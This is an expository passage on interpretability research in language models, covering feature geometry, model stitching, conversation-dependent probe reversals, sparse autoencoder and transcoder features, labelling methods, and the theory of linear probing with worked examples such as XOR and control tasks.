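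which is 1 for a vector perpendicular to all the others. For (1, 0) alongside (1, 1) it is 0.5, and halving (1, 0) lowers it to 0.2.

The paper's claim that a perfect linear readout requires a capacity of 1 holds for readers that point along the write direction, but not for all linear readers. The reader (1, −1) recovers the first feature exactly, although that feature's capacity is 0.5. A retrained reader could therefore sometimes recover what the capacity measure counts as lost, but not for all features at once if there are more features than dimensions.

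In the paper's simple model, a feature that is inactive during the new task doesn't change, because it doesn't affect the error that training reduces. Forgetting is worst when both tasks activate a feature but use it differently. Weight decay, a common setting that steadily shrinks a network's weights, can weaken even inactive features.

The experiment used a vision transformer trained on ten categories of images, two at a time. To follow features through training, the researchers used a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns one list of features for several versions of a network and gives each feature a separate write vector in each version. Accuracy on each task fell as the network learned new ones. The write vectors of important features became shorter but did not overlap much more than before.

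The researchers then built new readouts from the changed write vectors to see whether better alignment would restore accuracy. It did for the first task, but hardly at all for the others. They conclude that fading did more damage than misalignment, and they call the results preliminary. A readout trained from scratch might have recovered more, because the new readouts pointed along combinations of write directions, which are not necessarily the best read directions.

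### Between separately trained models

Nothing in training makes two separately trained networks use the same coordinates, so one network's later layers generally can't use the other's activations unchanged. Model stitching tests whether a simple translation is enough. Researchers run a text through the early layers of model A, convert the activation vector with a learned matrix and a constant, and feed the result into the later layers of model B. In an early attempt with two GPT-2 models, reported in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022), only three of 11 runs classified film reviews clearly better than chance, with about 70% accuracy.

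Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, had more success with pairs of models from the same family. They trained one map from the smaller model to the larger and another back, with a penalty if a round trip did not return the original vector. The table gives the loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. A lower loss is better.

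| Models | Smaller model alone | Larger model alone | Smaller, then larger | Larger, then smaller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

It is impressive that the later layers of GPT-2 medium could use GPT-2 small's activations well enough to match the small model's own performance. For Gemma, going from the 2B model to the 9B model raised the loss by 0.92 compared with the 9B model alone, so the typical probability of the correct token fell by a factor of about 2.5. Chen and colleagues describe the results in general as close to those of the original models, which is generous for Gemma.

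The maps can also transfer single directions. To move an autoencoder from the smaller model to the larger one, Chen and colleagues multiply its write directions by the matrix that maps into the larger model, and its read directions by the transpose of the matrix that maps back. Since the two maps roughly undo each other, this is an approximate version of the rule with $M$ and its inverse. It can't be exact, because the smaller model has fewer dimensions and its features can span only part of the larger space.

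On average over eight sets of texts, a probe trained on the smaller of the two Pythia models was about as accurate on the larger model's translated activations as a probe trained on the larger model directly. Transferred steering vectors for changing the language of a Gemma model's answers worked well for some languages and hardly at all for others. Features for sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred more consistently than features for subject matter, which tended to transfer either well or badly.

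One feature in GPT-2 small made an attention head attend less to the preceding text by shifting its attention to the marker at the start of the text. Chen and colleagues found that the transferred feature had the same effect on a head in GPT-2 medium, but they also found evidence of the opposite effect in that model, which they could not explain. Different heads can read the same write direction differently, so knowing the direction is not enough to predict its effect.

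*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes another approach, stitching with relative representations, which doesn't require learning a map. It replaces each activation vector with a list of its similarities to the vectors for a fixed set of example inputs. Rotating the space doesn't change these similarities, so the lists give both networks shared coordinates. A decoder trained on these lists can then work with a different encoder without further training.

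These experiments show that some separately trained models arrange many features similarly. Chen and colleagues tested only models from the same family with the same tokenizer, so their results may not apply to less similar models.

### During a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that a direction's meaning can change during a conversation, even though the model's weights don't. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions about general facts, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, with the answer filled in once as "Yes" and once as "No". They trained a linear probe to distinguish true answers from false ones using the activation vector at the answer. They then asked new questions after various conversations and compared the probe's scores for true and false answers.

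After a user declared it "opposite day" and the model gave two false answers as examples, the probe scored false answers as more factual than true ones. The probe may have learned to detect the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained another probe on questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, to find a direction that separates true from false answers in both settings.

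They tested this probe with two longer conversations, one about whether the model is conscious and one about chakras (energy centres in some spiritual traditions), in which the model ends up describing itself as a god. The probe still worked on general questions, but its scores reversed on questions about the conversation's topic. The model's accuracy also fell, from 77.8% to 0% on the chakra questions but only from 99% to 95% on general questions.

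In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they are conscious, the scores swung back and forth depending on whose turn it was. They changed much less after a clearly fictional sci-fi story. The reversals were somewhat weaker in Gemma 3 12B than in the 27B model, and the 4B model showed little change. The study used few conversations because each one needed its own set of questions.

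The fixed weights limit how such a change can happen. Each MLP neuron writes along the same output vector throughout a conversation. Only the amounts can change, and with them the mix of neurons and heads that contribute to a property. A different mix may now carry the truth of an answer along a different direction. Components that read along the old direction would then receive the wrong value, like the neuron in the 60-degree example.

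Alternatively, the direction may always have represented something other than truth, such as "fits the role the model is playing", which coincides with truth in an ordinary question. Later components would then read the correct value throughout, and only the researchers' label would be wrong. This explanation fits the results better, since the model's answers changed together with the probe's scores and, in the argument, the scores changed with the speaker. Lampinen and colleagues also favour a role-play explanation, but they have not established the mechanism. Training a new probe on the conversations would help show whether the model still represents the truth of the answers along another direction.

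The effect of steering also depended on the conversation. Lampinen and colleagues found a vector that made the model more likely to answer "Yes" when they added it just before the answer. The same vector made "No" more likely after the chakra conversation, but worked roughly as intended after the conversation about consciousness.

At first sight this seems impossible with fixed weights. Adding $\alpha v$ to the activations changes every reader's dot product by $\alpha\,(w \cdot v)$, whatever the conversation, apart from the effects of normalisation. But later steps are not linear. Suppose that $f$ is a feature with a value between 0 and 10, and $c$ is 1 in one kind of conversation and 0 otherwise. Two neurons read both:

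$$n_1 = \text{ReLU}(f - 10c), \qquad n_2 = \text{ReLU}(f + 10c - 10).$$

A later component that reads $n_1 - n_2$ receives $f$ in conversations where $c$ is 0 and $-f$ in conversations where $c$ is 1. Raising $f$ from 4 to 5 therefore raises the component's input from 4 to 5 when $c$ is 0, but lowers it from −4 to −5 when $c$ is 1. The feature's effect reverses even though the weights stay the same. Nobody has shown that Gemma 3 contains such a pair of neurons, but the example shows that an ordinary network can reverse a feature's effect.

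A researcher's probe is also a reader with fixed weights, but it is at a disadvantage to the network's own readers. Training adjusted those readers together with the network's writers, on a wide range of texts, while the researcher fitted the probe afterwards on a few kinds of prompt. Some researchers hope to use such probes as lie detectors, but Lampinen and colleagues warn that a probe may fail in conversations unlike those used to train it. Adding the opposite-day prompts to the probe's training data did not prevent the reversals in their two longer conversations.

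## What features describe, and how people label them

Researchers who want to explain a network need names for its features, although the network's computation doesn't depend on those names. Most of the features they have named in language models describe the input, the context around it, or a computation the model is still carrying out.

### Words, sounds and things

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. The autoencoders had about 1, 4 and 34 million units, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. When the model reads "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active units on the last word respond to the bridge itself, the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the word "Bridge" in the names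 of bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu. A single token can therefore carry features for a word, the phrase around it and the thing the phrase names.

The unit for the bridge itself doesn't depend on the English name. It had the highest average activation of all units on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in Chinese, Russian, Greek and several other languages. It also responds to photographs of the bridge, although the researchers trained the autoencoder only on text. It responds more weakly to similar bridges and other sights in San Francisco, and Templeton and colleagues are not sure why. The model may use weak activations for related ideas or for uncertainty, or the autoencoder may separate neighbouring features badly.

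Other input features concern spelling or sound. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports features for Arabic script and for DNA sequences written as letters in a one-layer model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that respond to the rhyme sound at the end of the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it".

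### The surrounding text

A context feature depends on more than the token where it is active. One of Templeton and colleagues' units was active on a variable that a Python program misspelled as "rihgt". The researchers then tested the unit on other inputs. It responded to the same mistake in C and Scheme, two other programming languages, but not to "turn rihgt" in a set of walking directions, so it isn't a general detector of typing errors. It also responded to correctly spelled code that divided by zero or passed invalid inputs to functions. They concluded that it represents many kinds of error in code, though they suspect that the model has other error features too.

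A second unit responds to the names of functions that add numbers. For example, it is active on "bar" when "bar" calls a function that adds its inputs, but not when "bar" calls one that multiplies them. When the researchers forced this unit to be active on code that multiplies 1 by 2, the model output 3, with an explanation that the function returns a sum.

Lindsey and colleagues found units for the language of a text in the first few layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, including some that are active on an opening quotation mark in a particular language. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Replacing one language's units with another's changed the language of the answer, but the model still gave a word for "large". Replacing the units for opposites with units for synonyms produced a synonym of "small" in the right language. This second replacement worked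 only at about four times the units' normal activation, which is a reason for some caution about how closely it matches the model's normal computation.

Features can also reflect the kind of document. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They used an autoencoder to separate such mixtures. Their one-layer model also had units that were active after "the" in texts on a particular subject, such as biology, and predicted nouns from that subject. These units reflect both the context and the next word.

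### Intermediate answers

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised the answer or worked it out through Texas, which the prompt doesn't mention. To find out, Lindsey and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million units. It is related to the sparse autoencoder, but it predicts what the MLP layers add to the stream instead of rebuilding the stream. An attribution graph traces the largest contributions between these units back from the answer to the prompt. Within one token, if normalisation is held fixed, an earlier unit's contribution to a later one is the earlier unit's value times the dot product of its write direction with the later unit's read direction.

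In the graph for the Dallas prompt, units for Dallas strengthen units for Texas. The Texas units combine with units for naming a capital to strengthen units for outputting "Austin". The graph also contains a path that bypasses the Texas units.

An attribution graph describes the transcoder's imitation of the model, so the researchers tested it by changing activations in the model itself. Suppressing the Dallas units weakened the Texas units and made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing the units for naming a capital made it output something other than a capital. When the researchers suppressed the Texas units and activated the California units from the same question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Some replacements that weren't US states needed a larger change before the model gave the matching capital.

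These interventions are good evidence that the model uses an intermediate step on this prompt, but Lindsey and colleagues chose their examples from the cases where their method worked. They estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

Templeton and colleagues found a longer chain in Claude 3 Sonnet, using a prompt about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They set each active unit to zero in turn and measured how far this lowered the score of "Sacramento" relative to "Albany", the model's most likely wrong answer. The five units with the largest effects represented Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and his team, the Los Angeles Lakers. The Lakers unit was only the 70th most active in the prompt and the California unit the 97th, so both would have been easy to miss. When the question was about the team's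 biggest rival instead, the units for Bryant and the Lakers still mattered most, but those for California and Los Angeles had little effect. Templeton and colleagues admit that they partly cherry-picked the example, and for some other prompts they found no interesting intermediate steps in that layer.

Claude 3.5 Haiku also computes intermediate results when it does arithmetic. To add 36 and 59, it estimates the rough size of the sum and separately computes the last digit. One unit in the last-digit computation responds when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and it strengthens units for numbers ending in 5. The same unit is active in academic citations when the volume number ends in 6 and the year before the journal's founding ends in 9. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Lindsey and colleagues replaced this unit with the one for 9 plus 9, and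 the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

### Rhymes and next tokens

The simplest output features, such as the units for outputting "Austin", make one token more likely to come next because their write directions align with that token's unembedding weights. A feature can also represent a word that the model will output several tokens later.

After the line about the carrot, Claude 3.5 Haiku writes "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Units for "rabbit" and "habit" are already active on the line break between the two lines. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these units and added one for "green" from another poem, intervening at one token at a time. This changed the probability of a different final word only when they did it at the line break. When they suppressed the "rabbit" units, the model also changed the words leading up to the end of the line to suit "habit". In a random sample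 of 25 poems, adding a unit for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in that word in 70% of cases. The researchers found such units in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder failed to capture them or because the model doesn't always choose the rhyme so early.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested for something similar in Qwen-3, a family of open models. They say a model plans only if its representation of a future word causes it to output that word and to choose earlier words that suit it. For example, the model should continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", because the word after that will be "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in over 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest models always chose "a". Setting the units for the future word to zero made the correct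 "an" less likely. In cases where a model had failed, multiplying those units' values by five made "an" much more likely. On rhyming couplets, the Qwen models often identified a suitable rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom adapted the rest of the line to it.

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to reproduce the experiment with single tokens in four open models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Changing units at the line break had no effect on the rhyme. The position where changes did have an effect was almost always the last token before the rhyming word, and the effects were large enough to change the generated text in only two of the seven combinations of model and transcoder. When the model had to write the whole line, adding a word's unit at the line break made that word the first in the line in 703 of 720 samples and did not change the rhyme.

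We would expect this from features that promote the next token. Jacopin selected units by their write directions, which favours such features and could miss a planned word stored in another form. A further test avoided this problem by replacing the entire residual stream at the line break, in every layer, with the stream from a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Small models therefore probably don't store the rhyme at the line break, at least in these poems. Jacopin doesn't think this refutes the result for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model.

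### Words a model could say

Anthropic's July 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, a method for measuring how strongly an activation vector pushes the model toward producing a given word, either immediately or later.

The researchers first compute how a small change in the activation vector at layer $l$ changes the final activation vectors at the same token and at later ones. They average this effect over many positions in 1,000 texts, which gives a matrix $J_l$. The lens vector for token $y$ is

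$$v_y = J_l^{T} u_y ,$$

where $u_y$ is the token's weight vector in the unembedding. The dot product of $v_y$ with an activation vector gives the token's score. Because of the averaging, the lens can detect a word that the model would say in a suitable context even if it won't say it in this one. Each lens vector also comes with a label, namely its token.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" vectors in the activations, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept produced the matching new answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These swaps took effect at earlier layers than direct swaps of the answers, which counts against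 the possibility that the "spider" vector works by already containing some of the answer "8". In a couplet with the planned rhyme "fight", replacing "fight" with "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light".

The lens vectors account for little of the activations. For two-step questions, the researchers used average activations to make a separate direction for each intermediate concept, then split each direction into a part that 25 lens vectors could rebuild and a remainder. The part they could rebuild contained roughly 10 to 15% of the direction's variance.

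| What the researchers exchanged | Answer changed to match |
| --- | --- |
| The lens vectors themselves | 60% |
| The part that lens vectors can rebuild | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the lens values held fixed | 6% |

A small part of the representation therefore had most of the effect on these answers, but much less effect on routine tasks. When the model was given a Spanish passage, replacing "Spanish" with "French" made the model identify the passage as French and name Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Similarly, changing the character count in the lens altered the model's stated count but not where it broke the line.

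Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares this content with the small part of brain activity that people can describe and use for deliberate reasoning. The comparison is about function, and the paper takes no position on subjective experience. Part of the result follows from the method, because the researchers chose the lens vectors for their effects on output words. The two-step questions are stronger evidence, since the swapped word is not the answer. Unless researchers extend it, the lens misses concepts that need more than one token. Its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

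### Causes and effects

To find out which kind of feature a unit represents, researchers have to look at both what activates it and what it changes downstream. Bricken and colleagues want a description of each, and want the two to agree.

An input feature should respond to its word or object in many surroundings. The most informative test of a context feature keeps the token the same and changes its surroundings, as with the function called "bar". A feature for an intermediate answer should affect the model's answers to questions that depend on it, but not to other questions about the same subject, as with California in the two questions about Bryant. A feature that promotes the next token is easiest to recognise by its effect, because strengthening it makes the model output the promoted token at that position.

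One feature can belong to two groups because its causes and effects can differ in kind. The code-error unit is active after an error in code. Forcing it to three times its highest normal value made the model report an error in correct code. When the code did contain an error, strongly suppressing the unit made the model give the output the code would have produced without the error. This unit therefore describes the context and also helps to predict what comes next. Similarly, the unit for the Golden Gate Bridge responds to the bridge in the input, but when Templeton and colleagues forced it to ten times its highest value, the model described itself as the bridge.

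Planned words are another example. Hanna and Ameisen found that the units for a planned word seem to represent the word in general, whether or not the model is about to use it. The unit for "green" that changed the rhymes is also active on the word "green" in ordinary text, even when the word is misspelled. Whether the unit describes the input or a future output depends on where it is active.

The effect can also depend on context. In the expression (4 + 5) * 3, the units for 4 + 5 promote the output "9", but they also feed into the computation of 27. Other units, which respond to the type of expression, help determine which effect dominates. Someone who studied only the first effect would label the units as promoting "9" and miss their part in the multiplication.

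### Writing and scoring a label

To label a unit, researchers usually start by running the model on a large collection of texts and recording the unit's value at each token. They collect the passages with the highest values and mark the tokens where the unit is active. Templeton and colleagues show examples from the top 20 passages for each unit, and also provide a random sample because the highest values may not be typical. A person or a language model then reads the passages and proposes a description.

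To score the description, researchers give a language model the description and some new passages, and ask it to predict the unit's values. Suppose a unit has the values 8, 0, 7 and 0 on the words "coffee", "tea", "coffin" and "desk". From the label "coffee", a model might predict 8, 1, 0 and 0, which has a correlation of 0.60 with the true values. If the label were "words beginning with coff", it might predict 8, 0, 8 and 0, for a correlation above 0.99. A good test includes passages where the unit is inactive as well as passages where it is active, because otherwise a label that is much too broad can score well.

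Templeton and colleagues had the language model Claude 3 Opus write and score descriptions of 100 random autoencoder units and 100 random neurons. The descriptions of the autoencoder units predicted new activations significantly better than those of the neurons. This supports the use of autoencoders, but a high score shows only that a description predicts when a unit is active.

The researchers also asked Claude 3 Opus to rate how well a description matched about 1,000 activating passages, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). For the Golden Gate Bridge unit and three others with simple descriptions, the description matched strongly activating passages well and weakly activating ones less well. For example, a unit for transport infrastructure activated weakly on instructions about which holes to put mechanical parts through.

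This rating measures what they call specificity, the share of activations that fit the label, but not sensitivity, the share of fitting texts that activate the unit. If a unit is active on 100 passages and 95 mention the bridge, its specificity is 95%. But if the collection contains 1,000 passages that mention the bridge, the unit's sensitivity is 9.5%. Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity harder to measure because it requires an unbiased collection of texts about the concept, and because a unit may represent something narrower than its label.

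### Labels that miss the output

A description based only on activating texts can miss what a unit does. The unit for adding 6 and 9 is active in tables of astronomical measurements, lists of costs and academic citations, which look unrelated until the reader works out the next number. Lindsey and colleagues recognised its pattern by plotting its value for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They then tested the description by replacing the unit with another.

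One remedy is to describe a unit's outputs as well. For each unit, Hanna and Ameisen list the tokens whose unembedding vectors have the highest and lowest dot products with its write direction, next to the texts that activate it most. They count a unit as representing a planned word if it promotes that word directly or if the word appears in at least five of its ten most activating texts. A list of promoted tokens is also incomplete, because it shows only direct effects. In the "accountant" example, strengthening the planned-word units had a much weaker effect on "an" when all other units were held fixed than when they could change, so much of the planned-word units' influence ran through other units.

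*ADAG* (2026) automatically labels groups of components in attribution graphs and tests each group by steering. The table shows some results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas.

| Machine-written label | Most likely answers after steering |
| --- | --- |
| Western state capitals | Austin (96.5%), Texas (1.4%) |
| State name bias | Austin (94.1%), The (2.8%) |
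| Capital city first token | Texas (93.4%), Oklahoma (3.2%) |
| Dallas Texas | Austin (52.7%), Oklahoma (22.1%) |

The first two groups have labels that sound relevant, but steering with them left "Austin" as the answer by a wide margin. Steering with the third group had a large effect, and the resulting answers suggest that this group helps the model name a capital instead of a state. *ADAG* found many weak groups with labels about other states and their capitals, so a plausible label is a poor guide to how much a group affects the answer.

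### Splitting, gaps and retraining

Labels can only describe the units that the autoencoder learns. Templeton and colleagues' smallest autoencoder had one unit for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven narrower ones. Larger autoencoders also had units for rarer concepts. A concept was more likely than not to have its own unit if it appeared in the text at least about once in $N$ tokens, where $N$ is the number of units in use. The largest autoencoder used only about 12 million of its 34 million units. By this rule, an autoencoder would need to use about a billion units to be likely to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

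A missing unit doesn't prove that the model lacks the feature. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found units for only about 60% of them. The model may represent the others with combinations of more general units. The researchers point out that "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" are together enough to identify New York City.

A related problem is absorption, in which a general unit fails to activate on some examples of its property because more specific units activate instead. The training objective can cause this even if the model represents the general property perfectly. Suppose the model adds (1, 0) to the activation vector for words that begin with S, and (0, 1) for the word "short". The vector for "sun" is then (1, 0), and the vector for "short" is (1, 1).

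An autoencoder could learn these two directions as separate units. It could also keep (1, 0) but learn (0.71, 0.71) for "short", a direction that combines both properties. Either dictionary rebuilds both vectors exactly, apart from rounding, but the penalty on active units differs.

| Word | Penalty with separate units | Penalty with a combined unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| sun | 1 | 1 |
| short | 2 | 1.41 |

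The combined unit gives a lower training loss, so training favours it. The encoder can do this by reading the general unit along (1, −1), which gives 1 for "sun" and 0 for "short". A researcher looking at the examples that activate the general unit would label it "begins with S" and find no mistakes among them, although the unit is inactive on "short". If every word beginning with S had its own combined unit, the general unit would never be active, and the feature would have split completely.

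The learned units also depend on the random initial weights. Bhalla and colleagues suspect that curved features are partly the cause. For example, if activation vectors are spread evenly around a circle, turning all of an autoencoder's read and write directions by the same angle doesn't change its errors or its penalty, so separate training runs can divide the circle at different points. Training can also get stuck in a poor solution, or leave different units unused, even when a better solution exists.

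### A faulty method or no single answer?

These failures may mean that the network has a definite set of features and autoencoders recover it badly. The absorption example supports this, since we know how the activation vectors arose and the dictionary that scores better on the training objective still gets "short" wrong. About 65% of the units in Templeton and colleagues' largest autoencoder were inactive on a sample of ten million tokens, and they expect better training to reduce this share. If autoencoders are the problem, a better objective should remove the gaps and make separate runs agree.

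The other reading is that no single set of features is correct, as Williams and colleagues suspect in the case of feature splitting. If so, improved autoencoders could still find different features while rebuilding the activations equally well. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether models are made of features or features are only a convenient description, but they think that similarities between the features of different models suggest that features exist in some sense beyond any one model.

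Neither reading fits every case. An evenly filled circle has no correct dividing points for an autoencoder to find. In the absorption example, a later neuron with the weights (1, 0) receives a value of 1 for both "sun" and "short". The general feature has no gap for that neuron, so a label that excludes "short" would misdescribe what the network uses. But autoencoder training uses only the activations, so we cannot learn from it whether the network contains such a neuron.

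## What it shows that a property can be decoded

A probe avoids the problem of labelling because the researcher picks the property first and then looks for it in the activations. If the probe predicts the property well on new inputs, the property is decodable, but it is less clear what that shows. Belinkov (2021) found in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, that researchers had taken high accuracy as a sign of good activations, of readable information, or even of how the network does its task, often without defining their terms.

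### A definition

Lee and colleagues propose a definition that makes the conditions explicit. Choose a model, a place in it (such as the residual stream after layer 14), a distribution $D$ of inputs $s$, and a property with a correct answer $y(s)$ for each input. Let $x(s)$ be the activation vector at that place. The property is "linearly represented" there if some matrix $W$ and constant $b$ satisfy

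$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim D}\left[\,\ell\big(W x(s) + b,\ y(s)\big)\right] \le \varepsilon ,$$

where $\ell$ measures the error on one input, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the distribution, and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. If $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the average is 1 minus the accuracy, so $\varepsilon = 0.01$ requires 99% accuracy. The language of a text met this standard in *CLaS-Bench* from layer 14 onward.

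We will call such a property linearly decodable instead, because the formula doesn't describe what the network does with the property. If we replace $Wx + b$ with a wider class of functions, such as small MLPs, we get a weaker kind of decodability.

The tolerance $\varepsilon$ should be well below the error of the best constant answer, which depends on the property. If 2% of the texts are in French, a probe that always outputs "no" is wrong only 2% of the time, so it passes at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ without using the activations.

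Lee and colleagues call this first condition representation formation because it concerns the steps from the input to the activation vector. Their second condition, representation use, concerns the steps from the activation vector to the output. It requires that a specified change to the activations, such as erasing the feature or patching in its value from another input, changes the output in the corresponding way. A property can meet the first condition without meeting the second, and Lee and colleagues criticize the literature for often conflating the two.

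### Information and accessibility

People often describe a successful probe by saying that the layer "contains information" about the property. This is a much weaker claim than it sounds. In information theory, the mutual information $I(y; x)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $x$ reduces one's uncertainty about $y$. A layer computes its activation vector from the text, so

$$I\big(y;\, x(s)\big) \le I(y;\, s) .$$

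Processing can lose information about a property but can't add any, a result known as the data-processing inequality. The raw text therefore already contains any information about the property that a later layer contains, and a decoder of unlimited power could find it there.

For example, the number 8,051 determines its prime factors, but few people could name them. Writing it as 83 × 97 adds no information but makes the factors easy to see.

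Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, concluded that a perfect probe gives insight into language, not into the activations. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) applies the data-processing inequality to the language model BERT. BERT's vectors provably contain exactly the same information about any task as the original sentence, yet they are much more useful in practice than the sentence itself.

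*Conditional probing* (2021) takes this as an argument against using mutual information to describe what probes measure, rather than against probing itself. A layer is useful if it makes a property easier to extract, so the paper measures how much a limited class of probes can predict from the activations beyond what they can predict from a baseline.

Using a linear probe seems the better response, because each neuron in the network is also limited in what it can decode. If a linear probe can decode a property, a neuron in the next layer could too, given suitable weights, but it couldn't decode a property that requires a ten-layer decoder. A linear probe therefore measures how accessible a property is to the next layer. It doesn't show that any neuron has suitable weights, and the probe's direction may differ from the direction along which the network writes the feature.

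### XOR

A small example shows that a layer can contain information without making it easy to access. Suppose that a layer holds two numbers. $A$ is 1 if the text is in French and 0 otherwise, and $B$ is 1 if it is a question and 0 otherwise. The property to decode is whether exactly one of them is 1, called exclusive or (XOR), which is true of French statements and English questions.

The two numbers settle the matter completely, but no linear probe can read it. If a positive output means "yes", the probe's weights and constant would have to satisfy

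$$b \le 0, \qquad w_1 + b > 0, \qquad w_2 + b > 0, \qquad w_1 + w_2 + b \le 0 .$$

Adding the two middle conditions gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b > 0$, and adding the first and last gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b \le 0$. These can't both be true. The best linear probe gets three of the four cases right.

Now suppose that the next layer has two neurons, $n_1 = \text{ReLU}(A + B)$ and $n_2 = \text{ReLU}(A + B - 1)$.

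| Text | $(A, B)$ | $(n_1, n_2)$ | $n_1 - 2n_2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English statement | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| English question | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| French statement | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| French question | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 0 |

A linear probe on the second layer with weights (1, −2) computes XOR perfectly. The second layer contains less information than the first because it gives English questions and French statements the same vector, yet probe accuracy rises from 75% to 100%. If the four kinds of text are equally common, the first layer carries two bits about which kind a text is, and the second carries one and a half.

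Training doesn't have to aim at XOR for a linear probe to find it. Take a neuron with weights that we picked arbitrarily, $r = \text{ReLU}(0.7A + 0.5B - 0.6)$. On the four kinds of text, in the order of the table, its output is 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.6. In a layer that holds $A$, $B$ and $r$,

$$1.4A + B - 4r$$

equals 0, 1, 1 and 0, which is XOR again. Almost any neuron that switches on for some of the four cases and not for others would do. A real layer follows thousands of such neurons, so many combinations of features can be linearly decodable in it without being of any use to the network.

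### Fitting random labels

The arbitrary neuron helps because it turns four points in a plane into four points in three dimensions. In general, a linear probe in $d$ dimensions can fit any labels at all on $d + 1$ activation vectors, as long as they are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on). The probe has to solve

$$w \cdot x_i + b = y_i \qquad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, d+1 .$$

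These are $d + 1$ linear equations with $d + 1$ unknowns, namely the $d$ weights and $b$, and general position guarantees a solution.

The residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions. A researcher could label 4,097 texts by tossing a coin and still find a linear probe that classifies all of them correctly. On new texts, this probe would be right about half the time, so only accuracy on held-out data is evidence that a property can be decoded.

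Testing on held-out data shows whether a probe has memorised individual vectors, but not whether it has learned the wrong rule. If all the French texts in both the training and held-out sets come from cookbooks, and none of the other texts do, a probe that detects recipes will score well as a probe for French. Barez and colleagues mention the case of parts of speech (noun, verb and so on), which correlate with how common a word is.

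### Control tasks

A related problem is that most words in a held-out sentence also occur in the training sentences, so a probe that can identify a word could memorise its usual part of speech. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well probes can do this. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 used in the real task, and kept that tag the same wherever the word occurred. "Cat" might be tagged as a preposition and "ran" as a plural noun. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag.

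A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The table gives some results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

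The large MLP scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on real grammar and 21.6 points higher on nonsense. Its 97.3% accuracy on real grammar is therefore poor evidence that ELMo's activations make grammar accessible. On another task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the same kind of MLP scored 92.3% on the real sentence structure and 93.0% on the random version. Dropout, the most common way of restraining probes at the time, didn't reliably help, but using far fewer hidden neurons did.

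Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be slightly more accurate on the first layer because the word's identity is easier to access there.

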